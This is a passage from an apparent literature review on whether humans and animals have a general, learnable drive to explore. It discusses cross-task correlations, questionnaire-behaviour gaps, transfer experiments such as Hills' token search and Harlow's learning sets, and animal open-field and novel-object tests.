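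People don't always explore alike even when two tasks have the same structure. Wu and colleagues, also cited there, had people search a spatial grid and a set of visual patterns, with the same rewards and number of choices in both. The randomness of people's choices was fairly consistent across the two tasks (rank correlation 0.43), but their directed exploration was less so (0.18).

Some evidence suggests that people do explore consistently across tasks. Witte and colleagues report that Jach and colleagues extracted a common factor from nine behavioural tasks, with value-guided choice at one end and directed exploration at the other. Koutstaal argues that earlier studies failed to find consistency partly because they measured exploration differently in each task. In her experiment, students always had two problems of the same kind on the screen and could move freely between them. The number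 of moves correlated significantly between every pair of four of the five tasks, with an average correlation of a little under 0.4. The fifth task, which used anagrams, was the exception.

Using the same measure in every task removes one reason for the results to differ between tasks, but it may also make them agree for the wrong reason. A person who likes to alternate between two jobs will do so in every task with this layout, whether or not switching helps them learn anything. Koutstaal calls the trait flexibility as opposed to persistence, and her evidence supports that description better than it would support a general drive to gather information.

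### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Questionnaires agree with one another more than behavioural measures do, but their correlations with behaviour are mostly weak. In Anvari and colleagues' sample, most of the four questionnaires correlated significantly with one another. Of the 28 correlations between a questionnaire and a behavioural measure, 26 were reliably below 0.2 and two were inconclusive. Witte and colleagues compared their two exploration traits with questionnaires on curiosity and openness. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant, even though the method was designed to remove measurement error.

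The questionnaires may measure something real that laboratory games miss. A person answering "I take time to read the whole menu when dining out" can draw on years of meals, while the games last only a few minutes and involve little fear or pleasure. Anvari and colleagues mention a study by Alessandretti and colleagues in which people who described themselves as more extraverted also explored more in daily life, according to their phone records.

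The questionnaires could also agree because they share a format. Someone who tends to agree with statements, or who likes to be thought adventurous, will score high on all of them. Research on risk-taking has faced a similar problem. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* combines data on 358 measures of risk preference and finds that behavioural measures are considerably less stable over time than people's reports of their attitudes and habits.

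Even consistent exploration in daily life would not prove that people have a general drive to explore. Anvari and colleagues point out that opportunities to explore occur together. Someone who travels a lot for work will meet more strangers and eat more unfamiliar food, and someone in a large city has more of everything to try. People's choices would correlate across these areas even if each choice were a response to what was available.

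### Search carried over from one task to another

The best-known experiment on transfer between very different searches is in *Search in External and Internal Spaces* (Hills, Todd and Goldstone, 2008). Participants first moved an icon around a screen to find hidden tokens. For some the tokens lay in clumps, so searching carefully near each find worked better, and for others they were scattered, so it was better to keep moving. Everyone then played a word game similar to Scrabble, in which they had to make 30 words from a series of letter sets such as SULMPA and could leave a set for the next one at any time.

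People who had searched among clumped tokens stayed longer with each set of letters. Hills and colleagues had assigned each participant's arrangement of tokens, so this difference is evidence that the first search influenced the second. In the same experiment, they also found that people who covered more of the screen left letter sets sooner. That is a correlation between individuals, so it concerns a stable trait rather than transfer, and either finding could be true without the other.

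The researchers concluded that one general process controls search in space and in the mind. A 2010 follow-up, *Priming a central executive search process*, reports that spatial search influenced word search at two levels of the task. However, Koutstaal cites Anvari and Marchiori's *Priming exploration across domains* (2021) as counter-evidence, so the effect is not firmly established.

If the effect is real, an unfounded belief about the new task is a simpler explanation than a change in the drive to explore. Someone who has just found tokens in clumps may expect words to come in clumps too, and staying longer makes sense given that expectation. A bandit agent with the wrong prior behaves in much the same way. The experiment also measured the effect within one session, so it doesn't show that practice leaves a lasting habit.

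Much longer training produced clearer transfer in Harlow's experiments with rhesus monkeys, described in *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949). A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. After several trials, Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. At first the monkeys learned each new pair slowly. After more than 300 pairs, they chose correctly on the second trial about 97% of the time. They had learned to stay with an object that covered food and to switch after finding nothing.

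Harlow's task is the animal counterpart of meta-RL, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* includes a version of it with pictures in place of objects. Harlow's monkeys transferred a rule to objects they had never seen, but the reward and the structure of the problem stayed the same, so each new pair was a new instance of a trained goal. The task also required little skill at exploring, because lifting either object showed the monkey where the food was. The monkeys got better at using that information.

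Other researchers have directly rewarded variety or effort. In *Variability Is an Operant* (1985), Page and Neuringer gave pigeons food only when a sequence of eight pecks on two keys differed from their recent sequences. The pigeons learned to vary their pecks, which shows that reward can produce varied behaviour. This isn't evidence of transfer, because the birds used the same keys throughout.

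Eisenberger and Selbst tested for transfer in *Does Reward Increase or Decrease Creativity?* (1994). Children who had earned rewards for highly varied answers in a word task later drew more original pictures. The tasks differed too much for a habit of giving particular answers to explain the result. But the children may have learned that the experimenters liked unusual work, rather than acquired a new tendency to produce it.

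Clay, Mlynski and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022). They rewarded some people for the effort they made in a memory task. Everyone then chose the difficulty of their arithmetic problems, knowing that performance would no longer earn anything. Those whose earlier rewards had depended on effort chose harder problems. The effect appeared in a laboratory experiment with 121 people and again in a series of online experiments with 1,457.

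This study comes close to testing for a general drive, because people carried a preference for harder problems from a rewarded task into one where it took effort and earned nothing. But solving a harder problem differs from gathering information, both tasks involved mental work, and this is a single study. Researchers could use the same design to reward people for inspecting options in one game, then tell them in another that inspecting loses them points and can't help.

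### Animals in new rooms and with new objects

Biologists usually test exploration in animals without training them first. In an open-field test, the researcher puts an animal in a bare arena and records how far it moves and how much of the arena it visits. In a novel-object test, the researcher records how soon the animal approaches something unfamiliar. Other tests involve releasing the animal into a new environment, such as a room with artificial trees for birds.

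Individuals are moderately consistent within such tests. Biologists measure this as repeatability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals. Bell, Hankison and Laskowski combined 759 estimates for many kinds of behaviour and species in *The repeatability of behaviour* (2009) and found an average of 0.37. Dingemanse and colleagues (2002) found values from 0.27 to 0.48 for wild great tits released into a room with artificial trees.

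Agreement between different tests is weaker and varies from study to study. Verbeek, Drent and Wiepkema (1994) found that hand-reared great tits that explored a new room quickly also tended to approach new objects sooner. But in *How not to measure boldness* (2012), Carter and colleagues found that a wild baboon's response to an unfamiliar food did not predict its response to a model snake, although researchers had used reactions to both novelty and danger as measures of boldness.

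Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg (2012) meta-analysed correlations between behaviours such as activity, exploration, aggression and risk-taking. The average correlation was weak, though still positive after they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Because the analysis covers more than exploration, it is only indirect evidence about whether two exploration tests agree.

Low repeatability makes weak correlations harder to interpret in animals than in people. If two tests each have a repeatability of 0.37, the observed correlation will be 0.37 times the true one. Two tests of the same trait would then correlate at only 0.37, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.19. Testing each animal several times and averaging would help, but an open field is no longer new on the second visit. A weak correlation between single tests therefore doesn't show whether the tests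 measure the same trait.

Biologists also disagree about what the tests measure. In *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution* (2007), Réale and colleagues proposed separating exploration (a reaction to something new) from boldness (a reaction to danger) and from general activity. The open-field test mixes all three. A mouse that runs across the arena may be investigating it, looking for a way out or just moving as much as it does at home. A mouse that stays by the wall may be curious but afraid. In *Animal personality: what are behavioural ecologists measuring?* (2013), Carter and colleagues warned that researchers often give one name to different traits and different names to the same trait.

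Measuring movement in the home cage gives a baseline for activity. Letting the animal enter the arena from a familiar shelter, and return when it likes, makes escape a less likely motive. Fear is harder to rule out because novelty can prompt both exploration and fear.

Correlations depend on differences between individuals, so even with perfect measures they could miss a drive, such as curiosity, that every member of a species has to the same degree. Experiments on whole groups are more useful for detecting such a drive. Butler (1953) put rhesus monkeys in a closed box and let them push one of two differently coloured windows. Pushing the right colour gave them a brief view of the laboratory, but no food or other reward. The monkeys learned to choose that colour and kept working for the view.

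This is good evidence that monkeys seek out new sights even when doing so brings no food. It doesn't show that they learned the tendency from earlier rewards, because natural selection could have produced it, much as a designer gives an agent a novelty bonus. To find out whether learning can produce it, a researcher would need to reward some animals for exploring in several unrelated tasks, then compare them with untrained animals in a test where exploring earned nothing.
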